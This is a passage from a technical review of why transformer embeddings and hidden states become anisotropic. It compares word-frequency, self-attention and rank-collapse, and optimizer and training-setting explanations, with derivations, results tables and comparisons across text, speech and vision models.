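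A steady increase is arguably the wrong prediction, because the drift of an unused row is fastest at the start of training, and the feedback between frequent words and the bias stops once the model has learned the word frequencies. This fits the sharp early drop but not the recovery or the late collapse of the smallest model. Machina and Mercer suggest that the pushes reinforce each other once the hidden states share a direction, so that anisotropy "snowballs", but they could not say what starts the process.

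## The case that self-attention causes it: sharp attention and shared drift

Word frequency acts on a model mainly through its output matrix, so it explains anisotropy in the middle layers poorly. Self-attention is in every layer, and transformers for speech and images have it too. In the workshop paper *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023) suggested that self-attention could be the source. They proposed that a common offset in the hidden states makes sharp attention easier to produce. Their evidence was a survey of trained models and an experiment on untrained weights, and they left open whether training creates the offset. In 2024, Godey and colleagues published a longer version, which changed the title from a question to a statement and added an analysis of BERT during training.

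### An untrained block with an artificial offset

A transformer block consists of self-attention followed by a feed-forward network, a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Godey and colleagues gave one block BERT's initial random weights and drew 16 sequences of 512 embeddings uniformly from an untrained embedding table. They drew a random vector, scaled it to length $N$ and added it to every embedding. Increasing $N$ imitates the drift other researchers had found in trained models.

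The outputs were slightly more similar to one another than the inputs. As $N$ rose, the queries and keys grew longer, and the attention scores moved away from zero, down for some random draws and up for others. Attention also became sharper, as each token's largest weight rose and its smallest fell. The researchers note that this effect is small when the offset is small.

They also found a fixed point, a value of $N$ at which the outputs were as long as the inputs. This length was of the same order as that of the hidden states in trained BERT, and they suggest that a model's representations stabilise near it. Layer normalisation is a simpler explanation. A BERT block ends with layer normalisation, and before training the gain is 1 and the bias is 0, so every output vector has length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ whatever the input. Embeddings with BERT's usual initial standard deviation of 0.02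 are only about 0.55 long. If a growing offset makes them longer, they must reach the output length at some point, with or without attention.

The rise in cosine similarity is more interesting, but it doesn't show which part of the block is responsible. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested the parts separately and together by feeding 2,000 sequences of random Gaussian vectors through untrained 12-layer stacks in the style of GPT-2. They then compared the last token's final vector across sequences. The average cosine was 0.0001 with attention alone, indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.25 with feed-forward networks alone and 0.46 with both.

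Li and colleagues trace the feed-forward effect to the activation function between the network's two layers. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so its outputs share a positive mean, which the next matrix turns into a common offset. For independent Gaussian inputs, a single feed-forward network with ReLU and no residual connections or normalisation gives an expected cosine of $1/\pi \approx 0.32$. A symmetric activation function such as tanh gives zero.

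Attention then strengthens the offset by averaging. Untrained attention is nearly uniform, so each output is roughly the mean of $T$ value vectors. Averaging preserves what the vectors share and shrinks the squared length of the rest by a factor of $T$. If the vectors start with a cosine of $1/\pi$, the averages of two different sequences have a cosine of

$$\frac{1/\pi}{1/\pi + (1 - 1/\pi)/T} = \frac{T}{T + \pi - 1}$$

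which is 0.98 for $T = 128$. Li and colleagues measured the same value in this simplified setting. In an untrained model, then, attention amplifies a common offset but does not create one. This weakens the untrained block as evidence that self-attention is the source, although training could still change what attention does.

### Queries and keys during training

The evidence from training comes from MultiBERT, a set of BERT models that Google researchers trained from different random seeds and released with intermediate checkpoints. Godey and colleagues ran 128 samples of WikiText-103 through the checkpoints of one model. For each attention head, they averaged the queries and keys over all tokens to get a mean query $\bar q$ and a mean key $\bar k$.

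During training, the two means came to lie along the same line in almost every head, pointing the same way in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last ones. This is unlikely to be chance, since the cosine between two random vectors in a head's 64 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 0.125. In one example head, the means started drifting in the same direction within the first few steps. In another, they started drifting in opposite directions only after 8 per cent of the two million training steps. The other seeds showed similar trends.

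Meanwhile, the dot product $\bar q \cdot \bar k$ grew in magnitude and the entropy of the attention weights fell in every layer. Godey and colleagues argue that the drift helps attention become sharp by enlarging the scores.

They acknowledge that their analysis correlates these factors without establishing causes. They studied training only in BERT because they knew of no intermediate checkpoints for speech or image models. This is a serious limitation because BERT also predicts words from a vocabulary with skewed frequencies. The rare-word account also predicts a drift in the first few steps, so the MultiBERT results can't separate the two explanations.

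### What cancels in the softmax

The argument also has a gap, because large scores do not make attention sharp unless they differ between positions. The derivation below is not in either paper by Godey and colleagues, although Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, split tokens in a similar way for a different proof. Write each query as the mean query plus a deviation, $q_i = \bar q + \delta_i$, and each key as $k_j = \bar k + \varepsilon_j$. Then

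$$q_i \cdot k_j = q_i \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot \varepsilon_j + \delta_i \cdot \varepsilon_j$$

For a given query $q_i$, the term $q_i \cdot \bar k$, where $\bar k$ is the mean key, is the same at every position $j$, so it cancels in the softmax. Subtracting the mean key from every key would therefore leave attention unchanged. The cancelled term includes $\bar q \cdot \bar k$, the quantity that grew during MultiBERT's training.

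Sharpening must therefore come from how the keys differ. The term $\bar q \cdot \varepsilon_j$ depends on the position $j$ but not on the query, so it makes all queries favour the same positions. Suppose three keys deviate from their mean by 0.5, −0.5 and 0 along the direction of the mean query. Leaving out the other term and the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the weights depend on the length of the mean query as follows:

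| Length of mean query | First key | Second key | Third key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

So a longer mean query sharpens attention, but every token in the sequence attends with the same weights. This could produce an attention sink, a position that receives much attention whatever its content. It can't make a pronoun attend to its own noun while a verb attends to its subject. That kind of attention depends on $\delta_i \cdot \varepsilon_j$, which doesn't involve any mean.

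Alignment between the two means can still matter if the keys differ mainly in how much of the shared direction they contain, so that $k_j = c_j \bar k$ with the $c_j$ averaging 1. Then $\bar q \cdot \varepsilon_j = (c_j - 1)\, \bar q \cdot \bar k$, and a large product of the means turns small differences between keys into large differences between scores. The same happens when the means point in opposite directions, except that keys with more of the shared direction then get less attention. But this requires the keys to have a dominant direction as well as a common offset, and the MultiBERT results on mean queries and keys don't show whether they do.

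The decomposition also shows that offsets of a realistic size do very little to sharpen attention in the untrained block. The artificial offset adds the same term, proportional to $N^2$, to every score, which moves the scores away from zero together but doesn't affect the attention weights. The sharpening comes from $\bar q \cdot \varepsilon_j$, which grows only in proportion to $N$. If the embeddings and weight matrices have BERT's usual initial scale, the standard deviation of this term across positions, after division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, is only about 0.006 at $N = 27.7$. This changes a typical attention weight by less than 1 per cent.

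A shared query can come from a learned bias instead of the hidden states. Godey and colleagues note that the mean query is $W_Q \bar x + b_Q$, where $\bar x$ is the mean input to the attention layer. In BERT, the bias $b_Q$ can produce any mean query, even if the hidden states are centred on the origin. Llama has no query bias, so its mean query has to come from the mean input. If the need for a shared query drives anisotropy, models without query biases should have larger offsets in their hidden states, other things being equal.

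Sharp attention also does not need anisotropic queries and keys in principle. For example, the keys of 128 tokens could be the positive and negative unit vectors along each of a head's 64 axes. The mean key is then zero and the variance is the same in every direction. If each token's query points along its own key and is long enough to give that key a score of 10, the token puts 99.4 per cent of its attention weight on its own position. Reassigning the queries could make each token attend to any other position instead. More generally, for any set of distinct keys of equal length, long enough queries can single out any one of them.

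So sharp attention is possible without anisotropic queries and keys. Gradient descent may still reach it more easily through a shared drift, which is more plausible for heads in which most tokens attend to the same place than for heads that match particular words.

The cancellation is exact in BERT and GPT-2, which add position information to the input embeddings. Models like Llama instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. An offset shared by all the rotated keys still cancels, but one shared before rotation differs between positions afterwards, so it can affect how much attention goes to near and distant tokens.

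### Rank collapse

A separate body of theory links attention to similarity without assuming that sharpness is useful. Attention averages vectors from the same sequence, and repeated averaging makes things alike. Dong and colleagues studied networks built only from attention layers and measured how far the tokens are from being identical. For a matrix $X$ with one row per token, they define the residual $\mathrm{res}(X)$ as what remains after subtracting the single vector that best approximates all the rows. For a network with one attention head per layer and $L$ layers, they prove that

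$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X^L) \rVert \leq \left(\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)^{\frac{3^L - 1}{2}} \lVert \mathrm{res}(X) \rVert^{3^L}$$

where $\beta$ bounds the size of the weight matrices. If the fraction in brackets is 1 and the residual starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than a hundred-millionth after three. When the residual starts out large, however, the bound can grow with depth and guarantees nothing.

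The exponent of three follows from the same cancellation as above. Score terms that are the same for every query give every token the same weights and therefore the same output. Only the term $\delta_i \cdot \varepsilon_j$, a product of two deviations, can make the outputs differ. The resulting differences in weights multiply the deviations of the values, so the differences in the output are products of three deviations. Halving all the deviations in the input therefore reduces the differences in the output roughly eightfold.

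This also means that drift could cause anisotropy more directly than Godey and colleagues describe. If a long mean query dominates the scores, all tokens attend to the same positions and receive nearly the same update, which makes the tokens of a sequence more alike.

Real transformers have two components that work against collapse. Residual connections, also called skip connections, let each token keep its own vector, and feed-forward networks can slow the collapse by stretching small differences. Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from three language encoders, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and tested them on 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. All three collapsed rapidly, both before and after training. The feed-forward networks did not seem to help in this test, but the researchers caution that removing the skip connections from a trained model gives its feed-forward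 networks inputs unlike any they received in training.

The role of layer normalisation is less settled. Dong and colleagues concluded that it makes no difference. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) describes a later proof that attention with layer normalisation still collapses exponentially for some kinds of value matrix. But *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) describes a result that layer normalisation can keep the tokens at any rank from 1 to full. These results are compatible because the outcome can depend on the weights.

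Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, showed that skip connections alone do not prevent alignment in very deep untrained networks. A special case of their theorem is easy to work out. Take $n$ perpendicular tokens of length 1, with uniform attention, no layer normalisation and a random value matrix that preserves length on average. Each layer adds the same vector, a transformed copy of the mean token, to every token. On average, this adds the same amount to every squared length and every dot product, and it doubles the squared length of the mean token. After $L$ layers, the correlation between two tokens is

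$$\rho_L = \frac{2^L - 1}{n + 2^L - 1}$$

For 512 tokens, the correlation is 0.11 after six layers, 0.50 after nine and 0.89 after twelve. A feed-forward network with a linear activation function would not change the correlation, since the network scales lengths and dot products equally. But multiplying each layer's contribution by $1/\sqrt{L}$ before adding it keeps the correlation near 0.003 at any depth. In experiments by Noci and colleagues, normalising the input to each layer, as GPT-2 does, also seemed to slow the rise.

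Their other main result counts against the idea that similarity between tokens helps attention. Under their assumptions, the squared size of the gradients on the query and key matrices is proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$, so at a correlation of 0.89 it is about 1 per cent of its value for uncorrelated tokens. When all the keys in a sequence are alike, changing the query and key matrices barely changes the attention, which makes it hard to train the model where to attend. An offset shared by all tokens is harmless to attention if the differences between tokens stay large. Rank collapse shrinks those differences relative to the length of the vectors, and layer normalisation then keeps them small by fixing the length.

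Long contexts can have a similar effect even in one layer. In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) treat untrained attention weights as a random matrix in which each row sums to 1. One eigenvalue is always 1, corresponding to the plain average over tokens, while the others shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a context of $T$ tokens. They prove that the stable rank of the matrix of dot products between output tokens approaches 1 as the context grows. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. They also observed collapse in untrained encoders from the BERT family, and in experiments it persisted when they added skip connections and layer normalisation.

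A stable rank of 1 does not imply that the tokens converge to a single point, although Nait Saada and colleagues describe it that way. Suppose the inputs are perpendicular and the attention weights have a standard deviation equal to their mean. The sum of the products of two tokens' weights is then about $1/T$, while the sum of one token's squared weights is about $2/T$, so the outputs have an average cosine of about 0.5 at any context length. The stable rank still approaches 1 as the context grows, because half of the squared length lies in one shared direction while the other half spreads over more and more directions. Convergence to a single point also requires nearly uniform weights, which are common before training but are the opposite of sharp attention.

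### One sequence and a whole corpus

Rank collapse concerns tokens from the same sequence, whereas Ethayarajh and most later researchers measured cosines between tokens drawn from a whole corpus. High similarity within sequences does not imply high similarity across them. If the tokens in each of a thousand sequences collapsed to a single point, and those points lay in random directions, the average cosine would be 1 within a sequence and about 0.001 across the corpus.

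Li and colleagues found this pattern in untrained attention. When they stacked attention layers without feed-forward networks, the average cosine similarity within a sequence rose towards 1. Their approximation for long sequences under uniform averaging gives 0.89 after three layers and 0.99 after twelve. But attention alone produced no measurable similarity across sequences. Rank collapse alone therefore can't explain the anisotropy that Ethayarajh observed, because something must also give different sequences a common direction.

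Feed-forward networks can do this, and so can frequent words in real text. The random inputs in this experiment had no frequent words, but any two pages of English share many, so their mean embeddings are similar. Suppose every vocabulary item has an embedding of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, and we draw two texts of 512 words independently from a vocabulary of 50,000. The cosine between the two texts' mean embeddings is about 0.01 if all words are equally common and about 0.87 if word frequencies follow Zipf's law.

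After one attention layer, the cosines between hidden states would still be well below 0.87, because the mean embedding is only about 0.12 long and the skip connection adds it to the token's own vector of length 1. But later layers can amplify the shared part, just as they amplify an offset from the feed-forward networks. This kind of offset requires both skewed word frequencies and averaging over tokens, but not a softmax over the vocabulary or training for sharp attention.

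## The case that training choices decide it: optimizer, batch size and weight tying

Two transformer language models with the same architecture and training text can differ greatly in anisotropy. In one pair of otherwise identical models, changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, raised the embedding matrix's $I(W)$ from 0.10 to 0.83. Every transformer language model has self-attention and a vocabulary in which most words are rare, so if either were enough to produce anisotropy, the two models should have been about equally anisotropic. The third account therefore attributes anisotropy to the training recipe, and its most developed version concerns the optimizer Adam.

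### Why the mean row stays put under gradient descent

Since the common-enemy effect pushes all but one row of the unembedding matrix away from the hidden state $h$ at each step, it seems obvious that the vocabulary as a whole should drift away. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that this overlooks the sizes of the pushes. The gradient on row $j$ is $g_j = (p_j - \mathbf{1}[j=y])\,h$, and the probabilities sum to 1, so

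$$\sum_{j=1}^{V} g_j = \left(\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_j - 1\right) h = 0$$

The gradient on the correct token's row is equal and opposite to the sum of the gradients on all the other rows, so the gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent multiplies every row's gradient by the same learning rate, so the mean row never moves, however skewed the word frequencies are. Momentum doesn't change this, because it replaces each gradient with a running average of past gradients, and those averages also sum to zero.

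Adam breaks the balance. For each number in the matrix, it keeps a running average $m_j$ of the gradient and a running average $v_j$ of the squared gradient. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the update is

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \eta\, \frac{m_j}{\sqrt{v_j} + \epsilon}$$

where the square root and division apply coordinate by coordinate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The $m_j$ sum to zero over the vocabulary, but once each has a different divisor, the updates generally don't.

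The divisors differ because of word frequency. A row gets its largest gradients when its token is the correct one, and this happens more often for frequent tokens, in proportion to their frequency. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also found that when the token is not the correct one, the row's average squared gradient is proportional to frequency. They measured $v_j$ directly in three models during training, and a linear fit on frequency explained 85 per cent of its variance on average. A word ten thousand times rarer than another therefore has an effective learning rate about 100 times higher.

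Early in training, the average gradient step on row $j$ is proportional to $f_j - 1/V$, so the total pull toward the mean hidden state equals the total push away from it. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, dividing each step by $\sqrt{f_j}$ makes the total push about 15 times the total pull, so the mean row has to move.

This argument still depends on some words being rarer than others. If all words were equally common, the $v_j$ would be about equal and Adam would leave the mean row roughly where it was. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk therefore attribute the shift to the common-enemy effect combined with Adam's scaling.

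### Coupled Adam

Their remedy, Coupled Adam, replaces every row's $v_j$ with the average of $v_j$ over the vocabulary. Each coordinate still has its own scale, but that scale is the same for every row, so the updates from the output layer sum to zero again. The rest of the network trains with ordinary Adam.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this on models with the GPT-2 architecture and 125 to 760 million parameters, using three random seeds per setting. They also trained models of 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters with a more recent architecture, once per setting. All the models used weight tying. The table shows selected results. The "relative offset" is the length of the mean row divided by the average length of a row, and the last column gives the average correlation between cosines and human ratings of word similarity.

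| Model and training tokens | Optimizer for embeddings | Test loss | I(W) | Relative offset | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 20 billion | Adam | 3.03 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| 125M, 20 billion | Coupled Adam | 2.97 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| 125M, 20 billion | Gradient descent with momentum | 3.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 2.6B, 52 billion | Adam | 2.257 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 2.6B, 52 billion | Coupled Adam | 2.273 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
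| 2.6B, 210 billion | Adam | 2.131 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 2.6B, 210 billion | Coupled Adam | 2.129 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

If all rows were equally long, the average cosine would be the square of the relative offset, which is about 0.67 for the 125-million-parameter model with Adam and 0.001 with Coupled Adam. Unlike $I(W)$, the relative offset does not depend on the overall scale of the matrix, so shorter rows alone do not explain the change. The run with gradient descent removes Adam's scaling in a different way and gives the same result, although it needed a learning rate 400 times larger for the embeddings. The benefit to the loss is less consistent. At 2.6 billion parameters, Coupled Adam's loss was slightly worse after 52 billion tokens and barely better after 210 billion.

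This is the cleanest causal evidence for any of the three accounts, because the offset nearly disappears while the data, vocabulary and attention mechanism stay fixed. But it concerns only the embedding matrix, and some offset remains in the largest runs.

### Does a fixed mean rule out a narrow cone?

If every row lies within an angle $\theta$ of some direction, each row's component along that direction is at least $\cos\theta$ times its length, so the relative offset must be at least $\cos\theta$. With a relative offset of 0.03, any cone containing all the rows must open at least 88 degrees from its axis, which is nearly half the space. An offset of 0.82 would allow a cone that opens only 35 degrees from its axis.

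A fixed mean row doesn't guarantee a low average cosine, because most rows can share a direction if a few long ones balance them. In early training, the rows for about 91 per cent of a Zipfian vocabulary move away from the mean hidden state and the other 9 per cent move toward it. If all rows started at zero, plain gradient descent would keep their mean at zero, but their average cosine would be about $(0.91 - 0.09)^2 \approx 0.67$, because cosine doesn't depend on length. Random starting values dilute this effect.

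A fixed mean also doesn't limit how unevenly the rows spread around it. An experiment that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk ran to tune the learning rate illustrates this. When they made Coupled Adam's steps about 5.7 times larger in the 125-million-parameter model, the relative offset rose only from 0.03 to 0.06, but $I(W)$ fell from 0.83 to 0.01. The mean row had a length of 1.32. If the rows had spread equally in all directions around that mean, the ratio of the smallest to the largest $Z(c)$ would have been $\exp(-2 \times 1.32) \approx 0.07$. The offset therefore can't account for the whole fall, and the rows must have spread unevenly around the mean. A dominant direction can thus remain even when Coupled Adam removes most of the common offset.

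### Nothing in the loss opposes the shift

Adding the same vector $c$ to every unembedding row adds $h \cdot c$ to every score, which the softmax cancels. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) use this to justify subtracting the mean row after every training step, which leaves the predictions, the loss and the gradients unchanged. The loss therefore does not counteract a shift that Adam starts. In the 125-million-parameter models with standard Adam, the relative offset was 0.67 after 5 billion tokens, 0.75 after 10 billion and 0.82 after 20 billion.

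The same cancellation limits what the shift can explain. If the unembedding matrix is untied, a common offset in its rows doesn't affect the gradients that reach the rest of the network, so it can't make the hidden states anisotropic. It can if the weights are tied, because the offset is also part of every input vector.

The offset can still cause harmful rounding errors, because it makes the scores large and computers store large numbers less precisely. Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates and measured how much higher the loss was, on average, than at the best rate. For the largest untied model, the average difference was 0.412 without centring and 0.061 with it.

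### Batch size and weight decay

Other settings also change the matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues built their 108 models to find out which settings matter. The models follow the design of OLMo, an open language model, and have 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings. They trained all the models on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. For each model size, they varied one setting at a time.

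Larger batches produced unembedding matrices with higher effective rank, especially in the smaller models. The researchers suggest that frequent words dominate the gradients of small batches and repeatedly push the rows in similar directions. But every run in this comparison used 8 billion tokens, so raising the batch size from 32 to 512 sequences also cut the number of updates from about 122,000 to 7,600. The higher rank may simply mean that the matrices stayed closer to their random, nearly isotropic initial values.

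In another part of the study, the researchers raised the training budget from 8 to 128 billion tokens and the batch size from 32 to 512, so the smallest and largest budgets had the same number of updates. Effective rank still rose, so the number of updates can't be the whole explanation. However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of larger batches from that of more data.

Stronger weight decay also preserved effective rank and lowered the average cosine between rows. This is what we would expect if the loss does nothing to oppose a common offset. Suppose Adam moves the mean row by $\eta s$ at each step, in a constant direction, while weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks it by a factor of $1 - \eta\lambda$. The mean row $\mu$ settles where the two balance:

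$$\eta\lambda\,\mu = \eta s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mu = \frac{s}{\lambda}$$

If drift is constant, five times the weight decay gives one-fifth of the offset, and the learning rate cancels out. This is consistent with Kulkarni and colleagues' finding that effective rank was largely stable across learning rates. The model is rough because real drift is not constant, but it connects their results to the argument about Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk did not apply weight decay to their embeddings, which may be one reason their offsets grew so large.

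A common offset barely changes the effective rank of a wide matrix, so we should check that the two studies are measuring the same thing. The standard 4-, 28- and 75-million-parameter models had average cosines of 0.91, 0.79 and 0.66 between their unembedding rows. If the rows were spread evenly around an offset that gives those cosines, their effective ranks would be about 54, 79 and 88 per cent of the maximum. Kulkarni and colleagues measured 49, 74 and 85 per cent, so a common offset accounts for most of the lost rank and uneven spread accounts for the rest.

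Anisotropy was a poor predictor of model quality. The smallest models performed best with weak weight decay, despite the low effective rank that came with it. Very large batches preserved the rank but increased the loss. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the geometry mainly reflects the training settings.

They also trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model to match Pythia-14M, whose loss gets worse late in training while the effective rank of its unembedding matrix drops sharply. The only architectural difference was that their model ran attention and the feed-forward network in sequence, whereas Pythia runs them in parallel on the same input. The OLMo model had neither problem. When they trained it on only 8 billion tokens in batches of 32, its effective rank was much lower, but the loss still did not get worse.

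So a small transformer trained on the Pile need not collapse in this way, and word frequencies alone can't explain why Pythia-14M did. The comparison is weaker evidence that the training recipe is responsible, because the known difference is architectural. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect the parallel layout but did not test it separately.

### Weight tying

Researchers have suspected for some time that weight tying contributes to anisotropy, partly because the larger Pythia models have untied matrices and high $I(W)$. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also suspect that it causes the offset that remains under Coupled Adam. Their zero-sum argument covers only gradients from the output layer, but a tied matrix also receives gradients as the input embedding, and these need not sum to zero.

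The output role influences a tied embedding matrix more than the input role does. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) reported this for recurrent networks, and Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found the same in transformers in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. They compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B by aligning their embedding matrices with a linear map, then taking the cosine between each token's two vectors. The tied matrix had an average cosine of 0.72 with the untied output matrix and 0.53 with the untied input matrix.

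In a tied model that the researchers trained from scratch, about 70 per cent of the gradient signal in the first thousand steps came from the output side. Multiplying the input gradients by five shifted the shared matrix slightly in the expected direction, lowering its cosine with the untied output matrix from 0.384 to 0.369. They ran each setting only once, so a difference this small could be noise.

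Their results suggest how tying could spread anisotropy, although they did not measure it. After 20,000 steps, the untied input matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with its random starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output matrix. The untied input vectors had therefore moved relatively little. When the matrices are tied, the output layer mostly shapes the shared vectors, and any offset they pick up there is also present in the model's input.

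Whether tying makes the matrix itself more anisotropic is a separate question, and Kulkarni and colleagues tested it directly:

| Model | Weights | Loss | Effective rank | Average cosine | I(W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | Tied | 6.78 | 56% | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 4M | Untied | 6.68 | 49% | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| 28M | Tied | 5.00 | 81% | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 28M | Untied | 4.97 | 74% | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 75M | Tied | 4.59 | 88% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
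| 75M | Untied | 4.62 | 85% | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Tying made the matrix more isotropic at every size and on every measure. The differences are moderate, but they all contradict the usual suspicion that tying makes the matrix less isotropic. The researchers propose that a tied matrix has to keep words distinguishable as inputs as well as outputs. Tying may also give the loss some control over the offset common to all rows, because shifting every row of a tied matrix changes the network's input.

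Both findings can be right. The input gradients may limit the large offset that ordinary Adam produces, but add a small one under Coupled Adam, which otherwise produces almost none. Training with Coupled Adam and untied weights would test this, but Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk left that experiment for later work.

### Do these choices reach the hidden states?

Supporters of the other accounts can object that a training setting may strengthen or weaken anisotropy without being its source. For Adam, this is largely correct, since the mechanism depends on unequal word frequencies. But it is equally true that unequal frequencies produce a large shift in the mean row only under an optimizer like Adam, so the large shift requires both.

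The hidden states are harder to explain on this account. In the models that Kulkarni and colleagues trained, final-layer hidden states had low average cosines and varied little. Batch size hardly affected them, although strong weight decay raised their effective rank. The researchers did not measure the middle layers, and their models were small, with only six layers. Effective rank depended less on batch size in their larger models, so batch size could matter even less in a model a hundred times the size.

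Better evidence that the optimizer affects hidden states comes from research on outlier features, which are coordinates with much larger values than the rest. A coordinate that is about equally large for every token acts as a common offset and raises the average cosine similarity, while one that varies between tokens creates a dominant direction.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that large adaptive learning rates for individual parameters, as in Adam, are crucial for outlier features to appear. Shampoo and SOAP, two optimizers that rescale gradients using whole matrices, reduced these features. The study's remedies worked in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the findings are less likely to be limited to small models. But one remedy was to remove the standard normalisation layers, so outlier features also depend on the architecture.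 The study targeted outliers rather than anisotropy, so how far the remedies would lower average cosine similarity is an open question.

Muon, a newer optimizer, also works on whole matrices. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that weight matrices trained with Muon had nearly equal singular values, while Adam's were uneven. Nearly equal singular values do not guarantee isotropic hidden states, because biases and activation functions can still add a common offset. Muon users typically keep Adam for the embeddings, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes, and the set-up in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) also uses Adam for the unembedding matrix. When Adam trains that matrix, rare words still get larger steps for the same gradient, so the mean unembedding row can drift just as it does when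 Adam trains the whole network.

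## Does it persist without rare words or without language?

Transformers that process bytes, sound or images can be as anisotropic as those that process words. The main evidence is a survey of about twenty trained models at the start of Godey and colleagues' 2024 paper. For each layer of each model, they averaged the cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states computed on a standard dataset. A high average in a model without rare words would be evidence against the rare-word explanation. But several of the surveyed models have a vocabulary with many rare items, or something close to one.

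### Characters and bytes

Five of the models build text representations from characters or bytes. CharacterBERT makes each word's input vector from its characters with convolutions (layers that combine neighbouring elements using the same learned weights at every position), then feeds these vectors to a BERT-style transformer. CANINE reads characters and shortens the sequence with a convolution before its main stack of layers. One version, CANINE-s, is trained to predict subwords, and the other, CANINE-c, to predict characters. ByT5, a variant of Google's encoder-decoder model T5, reads and writes bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. MANTa-LM also reads and writes bytes, but learns to group them into longer blocks internally.

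None of these models looks up an input embedding for a rare word. Godey and colleagues ran the validation set of WikiText-103 through all five and found significant anisotropy in at least one layer of each. The three models that use only characters or bytes, CANINE-c, MANTa-LM and ByT5, seemed to have higher average cosines than the other two. The decoders of ByT5 and the ordinary T5 both had extremely high average cosines.

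The two versions of CANINE are the closest thing here to a controlled experiment, because they share an architecture but differ in what they predict. If rare subwords were the main cause of anisotropy, CANINE-s, which predicts subwords, should have been the more anisotropic version, but it apparently wasn't. CharacterBERT and CANINE-s are weaker evidence because they still predict words or subwords. Godey and colleagues concede that the loss could push rare items away in these two models, but see no clear reason why this would make the deeper layers drift.

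Building words from characters doesn't cause anisotropy by itself. In Ethayarajh's study, the only isotropic layer in any model was ELMo's input layer, which also builds word vectors from characters, without using context. ELMo's output layer predicts words, which have the usual skewed frequencies, but this did not give its input layer a high average cosine.

### Speech and images

Godey and colleagues tested three speech models on recordings from Common Voice 11.0, a collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn from raw audio by filling in masked stretches, while OpenAI's Whisper learns to transcribe speech. In these models, each hidden state represents a short slice of audio, called a frame. The average cosine between hidden states was at least 0.2 in every layer of every model, more than five times the typical cosine between two random vectors in 768 dimensions.

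Vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token, gave mixed results. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, BEiT and DeiT were significantly anisotropic in at least some layers. ViT, the original vision transformer, had a low average cosine in every layer, and MiT appeared to be isotropic throughout.

MiT, the encoder of the image-segmentation system described in *SegFormer* (2021), is a trained model with self-attention that lacks the kind of anisotropy the survey measured. Every block has self-attention, although the sequence of keys and values is shortened to save computation. Each feed-forward network also has a 3×3 convolution, which lets neighbouring patches exchange information without attention. MiT could still have a dominant direction, which average cosine does not detect.

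### Convolutional networks

For comparison, Godey and colleagues ran the same test on five vision models they classed as convolution-based: ResNet-50, EfficientNet, CvT, ConvNeXt and VAN. All except ResNet-50 were isotropic by average cosine, and ResNet-50 became more isotropic with depth. This looks like good evidence for the self-attention account, since these models were given the same images as the vision transformers.

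However, CvT ("convolutional vision transformer") is itself a transformer, with multi-head self-attention in each of its three stages (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021). Its convolutions shorten the sequence of patches between stages and replace the linear maps that normally produce queries, keys and values. Like MiT, it is therefore a vision model with self-attention and a low average cosine. Both models also use convolutions and omit the position embeddings that ViT and DeiT add to their patches. These embeddings are the same for every image, so they could supply a common offset, but ViT has them and its average cosine was also low.

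The comparison also involves two kinds of vector. For the convolutional models, the researchers flattened each layer's output into a single vector before taking cosines, whereas a vision transformer has a separate vector for each patch. Flattening could conceivably hide an offset, but a short calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose the output has $P$ positions, the vectors at position $p$ have mean $m_p$ across images, and every vector has length $\ell$. The average cosine is then about

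$$\frac{1}{P\ell^2}\sum_p \lVert m_p \rVert^2 \;\text{ with flattening,} \qquad \frac{1}{\ell^2}\left\lVert \frac{1}{P}\sum_p m_p \right\rVert^2 \;\text{ without it.}$$

The first expression is never smaller than the second. Under these assumptions, flattening therefore cannot lower the average cosine, so it does not explain the convolutional networks' low averages.
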